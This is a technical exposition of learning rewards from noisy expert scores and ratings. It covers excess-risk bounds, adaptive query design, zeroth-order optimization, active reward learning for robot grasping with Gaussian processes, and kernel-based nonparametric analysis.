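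Scoring the winner again removes this selection bias if the learner forecasts from the new scores alone. In this example, 100 new scores give an unbiased estimate with the same standard error of 0.05. A Bayesian posterior mean needs no such correction if the prior is right, because it already shrinks extreme estimates, but a prior that is too wide leaves some of the bias.

With unbiased estimates, the expected excess risk is also at most the selection bias, which is the average amount by which the learner overestimates the value of the policy it chooses. As with any plug-in policy, the excess risk is at most the overestimate of the chosen policy's value plus the underestimate of the best policy's value. The second term averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and the best policy does not depend on the scores.

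With d features that amount stays limited however many policies compete. The error in θ̂ comes from only d independent Gaussian quantities, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality no prediction is off by more than its standard error times the length of the list of those quantities. That length averages at most √d. With an optimal design, the expected excess risk is thus at most

√(dτ²/n) × √d = dτ/√n,

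which is 0.158 for ten features and 1,000 scores. When the policies are few, the number of policies may give a tighter limit.

### Policies that fill a ball

The bound dτ/√n covers the worst arrangement of policies. If the feature lists fill a ball of radius 1, the excess risk falls much faster. The best policy's feature list then points in the direction of θ, and its value is |θ|. One optimal design takes the d policies that have one feature equal to 1 and the rest 0, and scores each n/d times. Each estimated weight then has variance dτ²/n, and the expected squared length of the error in θ̂ is d²τ²/n.

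The plug-in policy points in the direction of θ̂. If the angle between θ̂ and θ is small, the excess risk is |θ|(1 − cos(angle)), or roughly |θ| × angle²/2. An error along θ changes the predicted values but not the direction, so only the other d − 1 directions contribute to the angle. The expected excess risk is therefore about

d(d − 1)τ² / (2n|θ|).

For d = 10, τ = 0.5, n = 1,000 and |θ| = 1, this is about 0.011. It is of order d²τ²/n, so doubling the number of features quadruples the number of scores the learner needs.

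Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2008), in *Linearly Parameterized Bandits*, proved a general version of this result. Their learner repeatedly scores d policies with linearly independent features, fits the weights by least squares and adopts the plug-in policy. The excess risk is of order d²/n whenever the best policy changes smoothly with θ, which holds for balls, ellipsoids and other sets with a curved boundary. The occupancies of a finite decision process instead form a solid with corners, such as the triangle in the two-state example, so a small error in θ̂ can move the plug-in policy from one corner to another. The loss is small if the two corners have nearly the same value, but it can be as large as the error itself rather than its square. For K unrelated policies, the smallest excess risk that a learner can guarantee is of order τ√(K/n).

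On the ball, no way of choosing the queries beats d²τ²/n by more than a constant factor. The argument uses a step from the proof of Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis. Give each weight a Gaussian prior with variance 1/d. The inverse of the posterior covariance is then dI + A/τ², and its trace is at most d² + n/τ², because a query of length 1 adds at most 1/τ². Among matrices with a given trace, the one with equal eigenvalues has the smallest inverse trace. The expected squared error in θ̂ is therefore at least

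d²τ² / (n + d²τ²),

even for an adaptive learner. The fixed design that scores one feature at a time attains this bound exactly. Adapting the queries gains nothing in estimating θ under this prior, and the unavoidable error in the direction of θ̂ leads to an excess risk of the same order.

Shamir (2012), in *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reached the same rate by bounding the information that queries provide. The proof uses functions with a known quadratic term and an unknown linear part whose d weights are each +μ or −μ. When τ = 1, the divergence formula for Gaussian scores shows that one query provides a total divergence of at most 2μ² across the d signs, so n queries provide at most 2nμ²/d per sign on average. If μ² = d/(4n), this average is at most one half, and the learner gets a sizeable fraction of the signs wrong. Each wrong sign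 adds at least μ²/2 to the loss, so the total loss is of order d²/n. Shamir proves that it is at least 0.01 × d²/n for any adaptive or randomised strategy once n exceeds d².

Cumulative regret is larger, because a learner that must keep performing well learns slowly: the scores of policies near the best one give little information about the other directions of θ. A learner that uses m queries to explore the ball loses a total of order m on them, and about d²/m on each of the n queries that follow. The total m + nd²/m is smallest at m = d√n, where it equals 2d√n. Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis proved that this order is unavoidable, with a lower bound of 0.006 × d√n for τ = 1 and n of at least d². *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (2025) shows that regret still grows like √n for any constant noise variance above zero. With ten features and 100,000 queries, a regret of d√n averages about 0.03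 per query, while the excess risk of a learner that may explore freely is of order 0.001.

### What adapting the queries can gain

Even when only a few features matter, adapting improves the worst-case error by at most a logarithmic factor in general. Suppose that k of the d weights differ from zero, but the learner doesn't know which. *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport, 2011) proves that, for large k, every adaptive strategy has a worst-case squared error of at least about dkτ²/(7n). Random queries fixed in advance come within a logarithmic factor of that. A learner that knew which k features mattered could score them alone and bring the squared error down to k²τ²/n. With 1,000 features of which ten matter, dk is a hundred times k², and adapting can't save that factor. Using half the queries to find the relevant features and the other half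 to measure them fails in the worst case, because the hardest weights are so small that the learner uses up its budget before it has found them.

If the relevant weights are large, the learner finds them early and adapting helps, as Arias-Castro and colleagues confirmed in simulations. *Adaptive sensing performance lower bounds for sparse signal detection and support estimation* (2012) also examines a setting where an adaptive method provably beats every fixed one.

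Adaptation is more useful for picking one policy from a finite list, because the learner can stop scoring policies that are clearly worse. *Fully adaptive algorithm for pure exploration in linear bandits* (2017) tested this on options that were all nearly equally good, where scoring them uniformly is almost the best fixed plan. Its adaptive method still needed fewer scores because it dropped options once they had proved worse, and its advantage grew as the gap between the best option and the others shrank. In an experiment with five features, Soare and colleagues found that fixed designs spread their scores evenly over the five basic options, while a method that adapted in phases put most of them on the one option that best distinguished between the options that might be best. A method that adapted after every score found the same option, but its wider error bound cancelled the benefit.

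The simple formulas for least squares also stop holding when queries are adaptive. If a learner abandons every policy whose first score is poor, it never corrects the scores that were low by chance, so its estimates for the abandoned policies are too low on average. Collecting scores in batches avoids most of this problem. The algorithm of Lattimore and colleagues computes a near-optimal design for the policies that could still be the best, collects a batch of scores, discards the policies that now look clearly worse, and repeats.

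Other designs use the current estimate of θ to decide which errors matter. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which has people compare options instead of scoring them, puts less effort into comparisons with an obvious answer. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) weights errors in each direction of θ by how much they would change the resulting policy. For the ball, a learner using this weighting would ignore the direction of θ and divide its queries among the other d − 1 directions. That lowers the excess risk by a fraction 1/d, or a tenth for ten features, so most of the benefit must come from less symmetrical sets of policies.

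### When the value is not linear

Suppose that a policy has adjustable settings w, such as a robot arm's speed and grip force, and that its value F(w) is a smooth function with no known features. Over a short distance the function is nearly linear, so the learner can estimate its slope from scores on either side of the current setting. With one setting and a step μ, the estimate is

(y₊ − y₋)/(2μ),

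where y₊ is the score at w + μ and y₋ the score at w − μ. The two errors are independent, so their difference has variance 2τ², and dividing by 2μ leaves a noise variance of τ²/(2μ²). The estimate is also biased, because the function bends. In a Taylor expansion the value and the second derivative cancel, and the leading error is μ²/6 times the third derivative. Halving the step therefore cuts the bias to a quarter and multiplies the noise variance by four.

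The table shows the trade-off for 1,000 pairs of scores with τ = 0.5 and a third derivative of 1.

| Step μ | Bias | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.011 | 0.167 |
| 0.36 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.038 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| 0.01 | 0.00002 | 1.118 | 1.118 |

The best step is about 0.36, and it shrinks slowly, in inverse proportion to the sixth root of the number of pairs. If F were linear or quadratic, there would be no bias, and the learner should take the largest step the policies allow.

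In *The Cost of Mismatch*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured this noise while training about 1.09 million parameters of a small language model to solve school mathematics problems. Their method compares the score at the current parameters with the score after a step of size μ in a random direction. With d parameters, the noise variance can reach 2dτ²/μ². When the model generated new answers for each evaluation, the noise variance per parameter was 230 at a step of 0.01, about 25,000 at 0.001 and 2.4 million at 0.0001, close to the predicted hundredfold increase for each tenfold cut in step size.

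They then trained on a fixed set of earlier answers and used the same examples for both evaluations in a pair. Most of the noise cancelled, and the variance stayed between 0.02 and 0.04 for steps from 0.0003 to 0.01. The model's accuracy rose from 52% to a best of 64%, whereas with different examples in each evaluation it never got above 50%. Errors in a human expert's scores would cancel in the same way only if they came from something common to both scores, such as the expert's mood that day. The learner has to average out independent errors.

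How fast the learner can find the best policy depends on how smooth F is. Loginov, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Oracle Call Complexity, Rounds and Admissible Noise in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, settled the rate for functions with a single peak whose curvature stays between two positive limits. Their smoothness order β, which must exceed 2, means roughly that at distance h the function departs from its Taylor polynomial by at most a constant times h^β. The best possible excess risk is then of order

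(d²/n)^((β−1)/β),

and the step that achieves it shrinks like n^(−1/(2β)), which for β = 3 is the sixth root found above. Greater smoothness thus allows larger steps and improves the dependence on n, but the required number of scores still grows with the square of d. Under a stronger definition of smoothness the power of d falls to between 1.5 and 1.67.

Shamir had found the two ends of this range. For quadratic functions, the excess risk can fall like d²/n. For functions that satisfy only the curvature limits, it can't fall faster than √(d²/n). With ten settings and 100,000 scores, and ignoring constants, these rates give 0.001 and 0.032, and the rate for β = 3 gives 0.01. Quadratic functions are easier because two candidates with nearby peaks differ much more at points far from the peaks, so querying there makes them easier to distinguish. Shamir proved the slower rate with functions that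 differ very little everywhere, so that no query is much more informative than another.

Adaptation matters far more here than for a linear reward. Loginov and colleagues show that, for ten settings and β = 3, the excess risk can't fall faster than n^(−1/4) if the learner must submit all its queries at once, compared with n^(−2/3) when it can adapt. But the learner doesn't have to adapt after every score, because their method sends queries in large batches, and the number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

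They also worked out how much systematic error the learner can tolerate. A constant error in all the scores is harmless, because it cancels when the learner subtracts one score from another. An error that changes with the settings, by up to M per unit of distance, tilts the function and moves its apparent peak. If the curvature is α, the peak moves by up to M/α, which lowers the value by up to M²/(2α). For M = 0.1 and α = 1, the loss is up to 0.005, and collecting more scores does not reduce it.

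## A robot learning to grasp from an expert's ratings

A designer may know which measurements matter for a task without knowing how the reward depends on them. In grasping, for example, the forces on a robot's fingertips help predict whether its grip will hold, but no weighted sum of them makes a good reward, because squeezing harder helps only up to a point. Engineers have proposed many formulas for the stability of a grasp, but robots have done better by copying grasps that a person demonstrated by moving the robot's hand.

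In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) had a person rate the robot's own attempts instead. Rating takes less skill than demonstrating, since many people can judge a basketball throw but few could guide a robot arm through one. They treated the error in each rating as Gaussian with mean zero, so their expert is a human version of the oracle, scoring one attempt at a time.

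### Predicting ratings from outcomes

The robot's policy chooses control parameters, such as the angles of the finger joints. Each attempt produces a long record of movements and forces, which the method reduces to a few features called the outcome. A statistical model then predicts the rating from the outcome, which is much easier than predicting it from the control parameters, because there may be a hundred of them. However, the designer has to choose the features, and the robot can't learn from the ratings about anything those features leave out. Olsthoorn (2017), in *Segmented active reward learning*, describes an incomplete reward that measured only how closely a robot arm passed a given point. The arm passed the point precisely, but after a long detour.

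The model of Daniel and colleagues is a Gaussian process. It assumes that, before any ratings arrive, the rewards of any set of outcomes have a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance

k(o, o') = s² exp(−|o − o'|² / (2ℓ²)).

The prior variance s² determines how widely rewards vary. The length scale ℓ determines how far apart two outcomes must be before their rewards are nearly unrelated.

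Suppose the expert has rated n outcomes. Let y list the ratings, K the covariances among the rewards of the rated outcomes, and k the covariances between those rewards and the reward of a new outcome o. Independent errors add τ² to the variance of each rating, so y has covariance K + τ²I. If the learner predicts the new reward by a weighted sum of the ratings, w·y, its expected squared error is

s² − 2w·k + wᵀ(K + τ²I)w.

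This is smallest at w = (K + τ²I)⁻¹k, and for Gaussian variables no other prediction is more accurate. The posterior mean and variance of the new reward are therefore

μ(o) = kᵀ(K + τ²I)⁻¹y,

σ²(o) = s² − kᵀ(K + τ²I)⁻¹k.

The ratings y do not appear in the second formula. The chapter *Regression* in Carl Rasmussen and Christopher Williams's textbook on Gaussian processes notes that the variance depends only on the inputs, which here are the outcomes that the expert rated. With s, ℓ and τ fixed, the learner can calculate in advance how much a query will reduce its uncertainty, because the reduction is the same whatever rating the expert gives.

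Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.25. One rating of an outcome reduces the variance of its reward to 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.2. After n ratings the variance is 1/(1 + 4n), so four ratings reduce it to about 0.06. If the expert instead rates a second outcome whose reward has a correlation of 0.5 with the first, one rating reduces the variance of the first outcome's reward only to 1 − 0.5²/1.25 = 0.8. Two outcomes have this correlation when they are about 1.2 length scales apart. The variance for the first outcome would never fall below 0.75, however often the expert rated the second.

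Daniel and colleagues chose s, ℓ and the noise variance to maximise the likelihood of the ratings, and refitted them as ratings came in, so the ratings did affect the predictive variance indirectly. Such a fit can go wrong when data are scarce, because a jagged reward function with precise ratings can look much like a smooth one with noisy ratings. *Regression* illustrates this with data generated using a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. When the length scale was set to 0.3, the fitted noise level fell to 0.00005, and when it was set to 3, the noise level rose to 0.89. The likelihood was clearly higher for the true settings here, but it may not be with the handful of ratings that a robot collects.

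### When the robot asks

In each round of learning, the robot makes a batch of attempts, uses the model's mean prediction for each attempt as its reward, and shifts its policy towards the attempts with higher predictions. It does this with relative entropy policy search, which keeps each policy change small by limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive policies. New outcomes therefore stay close to those the expert has already rated, where the predictions are most reliable.

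After each round, an acquisition function, which is a formula for ranking possible queries, nominates one of the outcomes that the robot has already produced. The robot can't ask about an arbitrary outcome, because it does not know which control parameters would produce it. It requests a rating only if the expert has not yet rated the nominated outcome and

σ(o)/τ > λ,

where λ is a threshold set by the designer. The robot then repeats the attempt in front of the expert, updates the model and looks for another nominee. If either condition fails, it returns to practising.

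The threshold stops the robot from asking about outcomes that seem better only because of errors in earlier ratings. In the example above, with λ = 1.3, the robot asks only where σ exceeds 0.65. After one rating, it would skip every outcome whose correlation with the rated one is above 0.85. The robot never asks about the same outcome twice, so it can average out the expert's errors only across similar outcomes.

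### Tests on a simulated arm

Daniel and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated arm with five joints, which had to reach a target. The policy had 100 parameters. The true reward was 1,000 minus 100 for each unit of distance between the end of the arm and the target, but the model received only the five joint angles, so it also had to learn how the angles determine the arm's position. A program generated the expert ratings by adding Gaussian errors to the true reward, with a standard deviation of 20, equivalent to misjudging the distance by 0.2 units. They ran each setting ten times. When a person gave the ratings instead, using a vertical bar on a screen, the arm learned in much the same way.

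Daniel and colleagues compared four acquisition functions. *Probability of improvement* nominates the outcome most likely to beat the best one so far, and *expected improvement* also considers the size of the improvement. The *upper confidence bound* adds a multiple of σ to the mean, which favours uncertain outcomes. *GP Hedge* chooses among the other three based on the predicted rewards of the outcomes they nominated earlier. The final rewards were similar, but the number of ratings varied considerably. The upper confidence bound used especially many. Probability of improvement used the fewest, and although its final reward was the lowest, they adopted it for the robot hand.

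Raising λ to 1.3 did not harm performance. At 1.5 the robot needed about half as many ratings as at 1.3, but its reward was moderately lower. Performance got worse at 2, and the robot failed to learn when λ was changed by an order of magnitude. Ending a round's questions as soon as the nominated outcome was one that already had a rating also saved many queries, without lowering the final reward.

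Modelling outcomes also helped. After 50 ratings, a standard method that predicted ratings directly from the 100 control parameters had not found a good solution, and the outcome-based method was significantly better.

Another experiment compared ratings with demonstrations. The simulated movements had to pass through one or two given points. The competing method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, inferred a reward from imperfect demonstrations that came within 0.1 units of the points. The table shows the average reward of the best policy each method found.

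| Task | Source of the reward | 5 interactions | 10 interactions | 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point | Ratings | 995 | 999 | 999 |
| One point | Demonstrations | 983 | 977 | 984 |
| Two points | Ratings | 971 | 998 | 999 |
| Two points | Demonstrations | 994 | 996 | 996 |

Demonstrations did better than ratings only on the harder task with five interactions. A rating and a demonstration each count as one interaction, although a demonstration probably takes a person more effort.

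### Grasping a box, then a pestle

The real robot was a five-fingered hand with 15 joints on a seven-jointed arm. It had no camera and no information about the object, and the outcome consisted of the forces at its fingertips. The object was a cardboard box, 7.5 by 5.5 by 2 centimetres, holding 350 grams of metal bars so that a weak grip would fail. In each of three trials, the robot made ten rounds of 15 attempts, with λ = 3. The expert could give any rating between −1,000 and 1,000.

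Since nobody knew the true reward, Daniel and colleagues graded the grasps separately afterwards. A grasp got −1 if the robot failed to lift the box or a small disturbance made it slip, 0 if the grip was stable but the box had turned, and 1 if the grip was stable and the box had not turned. The robot learned to make successful grasps in all three trials. It asked for six ratings in the first trial and twelve in the second, out of 150 attempts each.

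In the third trial, the robot asked for 27 ratings because a thumb joint broke after about 80 attempts. It could no longer reproduce its good grasps and began to try others. Their outcomes were far from any rated one, where σ is large, so the robot asked for more ratings and found a new way to hold the box, although nobody had programmed it to detect a fault.

For comparison, the robot also learned from a hand-written reward for reaching a target total force. It picked up the box reliably by the end of two trials and in ten of the last 15 attempts of the third, but it did not keep the box's orientation. Daniel and colleagues call this formula naive, and a better one might have produced results closer to those of the learned reward. Still, the expert did not need to know which pattern of forces had turned the box to give that grasp a lower rating.

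They then gave the robot a wooden pestle, 18 centimetres long and thicker at one end, and let it reuse the ratings from the first trial with the box. It learned to grasp the pestle reliably without any new ratings. The learned reward carried over because it depended on fingertip forces, not joint angles, which had to change with the shape of the object. This was only one trial, with an object of similar size.

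So few ratings were enough partly because the robot practised on predicted rewards, so the expert didn't have to rate every attempt. The task also didn't require the best possible grasp, since any stable grasp in the right orientation got full marks. A robot that had to find the best one would need to distinguish between rewards that were much closer together.

### Asking only when the answer could change the policy

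Probability of improvement favors outcomes likely to have high rewards, without measuring how a rating would change the robot's policy. Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015), in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, introduced a criterion called expected policy divergence, which measures that change. For each candidate outcome, the learner takes two hypothetical ratings, one standard deviation above and below its prediction. It adds each to the model in turn, computes the next policy, and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the policy it would have adopted without asking. It omits the case where the rating equals the prediction, because such a rating would not change the mean. The robot asks the expert to rate the outcome with the largest average divergence, if that exceeds a threshold. Like the method of Lindner and colleagues, this directs queries to the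 parts of the reward that affect the choice of policy.

On the five-jointed arm, the new criterion reached about the same reward as probability of improvement with fewer ratings. With the new criterion, the robot requested more ratings early on and stopped once the policy had settled, after about 400 attempts, whereas with probability of improvement it kept requesting them. Daniel and colleagues then removed two restrictions that had kept the number of queries down: the rule about outcomes that already had a rating and a limit on how far back the robot could look for nominees. Without these restrictions, probability of improvement needed almost twice as many ratings but reached its best performance sooner, while the new criterion needed about as many ratings as before.

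They also tested both criteria on a simulated pendulum that a motor had to swing upright. The motor was too weak to lift it directly, so the robot had to swing it the other way first. Expected policy divergence did slightly better than the other criterion with less than half as many ratings. On a real robot with a one-metre pendulum, the model also received the pendulum's energy as a feature. The right target for the energy is hard to write down, but the robot could learn it from ratings. It succeeded in all three trials, with about eight ratings on average, and in one of them it learned to swing back twice before the final swing. They did not compare the two criteria on the real robot, so the evidence that expected policy divergence needs fewer ratings comes from simulation.

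The 2015 paper also includes the noise variance in the predictive variance σ², so the ratio σ/τ never falls below 1. With λ = 1.3, the robot asks when the variance of the reward itself exceeds 0.69τ². Under the 2014 formula, the same threshold is 1.69τ². Anyone who reuses these values of λ has to know which formula goes with them.

The researchers themselves were the experts in all the real-robot experiments. They knew the method and the task, and ordinary users might give less consistent ratings. Daniel and colleagues left for future work how well non-experts could teach the robot.

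### Bits per rating

Daniel and colleagues admit that people are better at relative judgements than absolute ones, but they still preferred ratings because a comparison between two attempts conveys only one bit and doesn't show how strong the preference is. They cite a 1956 review by the psychologist George Miller, which estimated the most information people can transmit when they judge a stimulus on a single dimension. This limit, called channel capacity, ranged from 1.6 bits for the curvature of lines to 3.9 bits for the position of a pointer on a scale, equivalent to telling three to 15 categories apart without error.

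As an illustration, one can convert these figures into a noise level with the formula for the information in a score, ½ log₂(1 + s²/τ²). Solving for the signal-to-noise ratio gives

s²/τ² = 2^(2C) − 1,

where C is the number of bits. The ratio is about 8 for 1.6 bits and about 222 for 3.9 bits. If true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the typical rating error τ would be between 0.07 and 0.35. But Miller's figures are upper limits for simple sights, sounds and tastes, and nobody derived them from ratings of robots. Judging a grasp involves several dimensions, which tends to raise the limit, but it also involves uncertainty about what counts as good.

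The argument for ratings would hold even with figures lower than Miller's. A rating conveys more than one bit, and so more than even an error-free comparison, whenever s²/τ² exceeds 3, or τ is below about 0.58 times s. This advantage may shrink as the robot improves and its attempts earn more similar rewards. For the programmed expert with τ = 20, a rating conveys 2.6 bits when the rewards of the attempts have a standard deviation of about 120, but only half a bit when they have a standard deviation of 20. Comparisons also become less reliable when the attempts are nearly equal, so it is unclear whether ratings or comparisons are better late in training.

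Human errors may not have a fixed size, either. In one experiment that Miller reviewed, changing the range of the tones by a factor of about 20 hardly changed the number of bits that listeners transmitted. If their errors had stayed the same size, a wider range would have let them tell more tones apart. Experts who rate robots may similarly stretch their scale to fit the attempts they see, so both τ and the meaning of a given rating could change during training.

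### Human ratings in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods that learn from human ratings tend to treat them as ordered categories. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) repeat the argument that a comparison gives only one bit, but their method uses only the order of the ratings. It draws one attempt from each category, ranks the attempts by predicted reward, and adjusts the reward model to reduce the squared difference between these ranks and the human categories. A rater's uneven scale therefore does no harm, but the learner ignores the size of the differences between ratings. Daniel and colleagues had considered that information a main advantage of ratings.

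Eight people tested the method by rating simulated robots, giving 100 ratings per task. They chose to use between four and twelve categories and reported a low workload, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. On both tasks, the learned rewards produced better policies than the rewards from an earlier rating-based method. The participants often gave different ratings to attempts with similar programmed rewards. Kharyal and colleagues think this shows preferences that the programmed reward misses, but inconsistent rating would produce the same pattern. Their theoretical guarantees assume that people sort attempts into categories without error, so they do not cover the noise that Daniel and colleagues included in their model. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) combines the two views by treating each rating as both a category and a number, but leaves tests on robots to future work.

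Researchers working with real robots increasingly use human ratings to train or check automatic judges. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models, which take in images and text, to score videos of robots from 1 to 5. In the scoring guide, reproduced in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), 1 means no visible progress towards the goal and 5 means that every requirement is met. In simulation, robots learned about equally fast from five-level and continuous progress scores, and more slowly from a learned success-or-failure score. Lee and colleagues chose five levels because people can apply them more consistently. A five-level score carries at most 2.3 bits, within Miller's range. People verified the scores of the 2,831 test episodes. A robot trained with a RoboReward model's scores did better than one trained with scores from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER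 1.5, but human-provided rewards still worked best. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) replaced the human rater with Gemini, using its ratings to train a real arm to sweep a bowl, open a drawer and pick up a banana.

Large-scale training can also work with cruder feedback. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. They labelled the outcome of each attempt, and experts sometimes took over to correct mistakes. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the work the robots completed per hour and roughly halved their failures.

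Other recent work keeps the active querying of Daniel and colleagues but asks for comparisons instead of ratings. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) chooses the pair of movements whose comparison should give the most information about the reward. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) also keeps a Gaussian process that predicts rewards from outcomes. In its simulations, the Gaussian process kept improving with more answers, while a linear reward model stopped improving before its rate of wrong preferences fell to 10%. Noisier answers required more queries but increased the relative advantage of active querying, since the learner could avoid questions whose answers were uncertain only because of noise.

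## Rewards and policies with infinitely many dimensions

The robot in the grasping experiments learned to hold a box from as few as six ratings, even though its Gaussian process is a linear model with infinitely many features. For linear rewards, the number of scores a learner needs grows with the number of features or with its square. Six ratings were enough partly because nearly all of the Gaussian process's features hardly affect the reward. Bhatia and colleagues worked out how much this helps when the policies, too, may have infinitely many dimensions.

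Bhatia and colleagues call the problem "doubly nonparametric" because neither the reward nor the policy has a fixed number of parameters. Earlier theory usually allowed this for only one of the two. In most work on bandits, for example, the unknown function could be very complicated, but its inputs had a fixed number of coordinates, like the settings of a robot arm. Bhatia and colleagues had neural networks in mind, which can represent both rewards and policies, and they wanted to know how the number of queries depends on the sizes of the reward class and the policy class.

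### Functions as lists of coefficients

A sound is a sum of pure tones, each with its own loudness. In the same way, a reward that depends on a robot's joint angles is a sum of basis functions φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, each multiplied by a coefficient. The reward is then an infinite list of coefficients c₁, c₂, c₃, …, and a learner with finitely many scores can only hope to estimate it if the later coefficients are small. A reproducing kernel Hilbert space is a space of functions whose norm enforces this:

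‖f‖² = c₁²/μ₁ + c₂²/μ₂ + c₃²/μ₃ + …

The μ_j are positive numbers called eigenvalues that shrink towards zero. If a function has norm 1, its coefficient on the jth basis function is at most √μ_j. For example, if μ_j = 1/j², the tenth coefficient is at most 0.1 and the hundredth at most 0.01. Later basis functions usually oscillate faster, so the norm penalises jagged functions.

The basis functions and eigenvalues come from a kernel k(x, z), which measures how similar two inputs are. The covariance function in the robot's Gaussian process is one example. Under mild conditions, Mercer's theorem gives k(x, z) = Σ μ_j φ_j(x) φ_j(z). The inner product corresponding to the norm is the sum of the products of two functions' matching coefficients, each divided by μ_j. As a function of z, the kernel has coefficients μ_j φ_j(x), so its inner product with f is Σ c_j φ_j(x), which is f(x). This "reproducing"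 property means that two functions that are close in norm are also close at every input.

The more slowly the eigenvalues shrink, the larger the class of functions of norm 1. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) gives the rate for the Matérn kernels, a widely used family with a smoothness parameter ν. With d inputs, the jth eigenvalue shrinks like j^(−b), where b = 1 + 2ν/d. For ν = 2.5, the rate is j^(−6) if the reward depends on one joint angle and j^(−2) if it depends on five. The eigenvalues of the kernel that Daniel and colleagues used for grasping shrink exponentially, so its class is much smaller.

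Theorists often summarise the decay of the eigenvalues in a single number, the effective dimension. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a count of the active directions at a chosen level λ. Each eigenvalue μ contributes μ/(μ + λ), which is nearly 1 when μ is far above λ and nearly 0 when it is far below. With μ_j = 1/j² and λ = 0.01, the infinitely many contributions sum to about 15.

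### A known map from policies to values

Bhatia and colleagues write the value of a policy as

F(π, r) = ⟨r, Mπ⟩.

The angle brackets denote the inner product of the reward space. The learner knows M, a linear map that turns a policy into an element of that space. In a finite decision process, M would contain the dynamics, which determine how often each policy visits each state. The true reward has norm 1, and every policy has norm at most 1.

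Suppose the reward and the policy have coefficients r_j and π_j, and M simply multiplies the jth policy coefficient by a number ν_j. With eigenvalues μ_r,j for rewards and μ_π,j for policies, the value is Σ ν_j r_j π_j / μ_r,j. It looks simpler after rescaling. Let a_j = r_j/√μ_r,j and b_j = π_j/√μ_π,j, so that the list a has length 1 and the list b has length at most 1. Then

F = Σ √ζ_j a_j b_j, with ζ_j = ν_j² μ_π,j / μ_r,j.

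Both classes and the map M now affect the problem only through the numbers ζ_j, and √ζ_j is the most that direction j can contribute to the value of any policy. A more complicated M reduces to the same form, because any such map amounts to a rotation, a stretch by √ζ_j along each direction j, and another rotation. If the √ζ_j shrink quickly, the learner loses little by ignoring all but the first few directions.

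### From errors in the reward to excess risk

The learner chooses n policies before it sees any scores. It submits them as queries, fits a reward r̂ by ridge regression and adopts the plug-in policy. Bhatia and colleagues derive an upper bound on the excess risk and choose the queries that make this bound small. They don't minimize the expected excess risk itself because it depends on the unknown reward and the number of possible query sets is enormous.

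Their Theorem 1 measures the error in r̂ as policies experience it. Let â_j be the estimate of a_j, and let

D² = Σ ζ_j (a_j − â_j)².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, r̂ gives the value of every policy to within D. The plug-in policy's excess risk is therefore at most 2D, as it is for any estimate of policy values with maximum error D. A large error in a direction with a tiny ζ_j has little effect, because that direction can't raise or lower any policy's value by much.

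The expected value of D² splits into a bias term and a noise term. Suppose the learner gives direction j a share q_j of its n queries, which means submitting the policy with b_j = 1 and all other entries 0. The average of these scores is √ζ_j a_j plus an error with variance τ²/(nq_j). Ridge regression with penalty λ multiplies the average by q_jζ_j/(q_jζ_j + λ) to predict the value of that policy. The expected squared error in this direction is therefore

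ζ_j a_j² × (λ/(q_jζ_j + λ))² + (τ²/(nq_j)) × (q_jζ_j/(q_jζ_j + λ))².

The first part is bias from shrinking the estimate towards zero, and the second is noise. If the learner never queries direction j, the estimate there stays at zero, so the noise is zero and the bias is the full ζ_j a_j², however many scores the learner collects in other directions.

Theorem 1 gives the same split for any set of queries, with a noise term proportional to τ²/n. The queries affect it only through their covariance, the average of ππᵀ over the submitted policies, so two sets with the same covariance are equally good. For example, scoring (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often gives the same covariance as scoring (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 equally often.

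### Querying the directions that matter most

If the learner divides its n queries equally among J directions, each direction gets n/J queries, so the noise variance is at most τ²J/n per direction and τ²J²/n in total. This total is the d²τ²/n of the finite-dimensional ball, with J in place of d. If the learner simply averages the scores, no other division of the queries among these directions gives a smaller total.

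The learner should choose the J directions with the largest ζ_j, because the others then matter least. The squares of the a_j add up to 1, so the worst case is a reward that lies entirely in the first direction left out, which gives a squared bias of ζ_(J+1). If ζ_j decays like j^(−β), this is about J^(−β), and the squared error is at most roughly

J^(−β) + τ²J²/n.

The table shows both terms for β = 2, τ = 0.5 and 2,500 scores, which is an effective query count n/τ² of 10,000.

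| Directions queried | Scores per direction | Bias from the rest | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 0.040 | 0.0025 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 250 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 125 | 0.0025 | 0.040 | 0.043 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.0004 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The two terms are equal when J = (n/τ²)^(1/(β+2)), and the squared error is then of order

(τ²/n)^(β/(β+2)).

Bhatia and colleagues set τ = 1 in their proof. Keeping τ² through the same steps gives the formula above, so accuracy again depends only on the effective query count. The number of directions the learner explores grows slowly with the number of scores. At β = 2, 16 times as many scores only doubles the number of directions.

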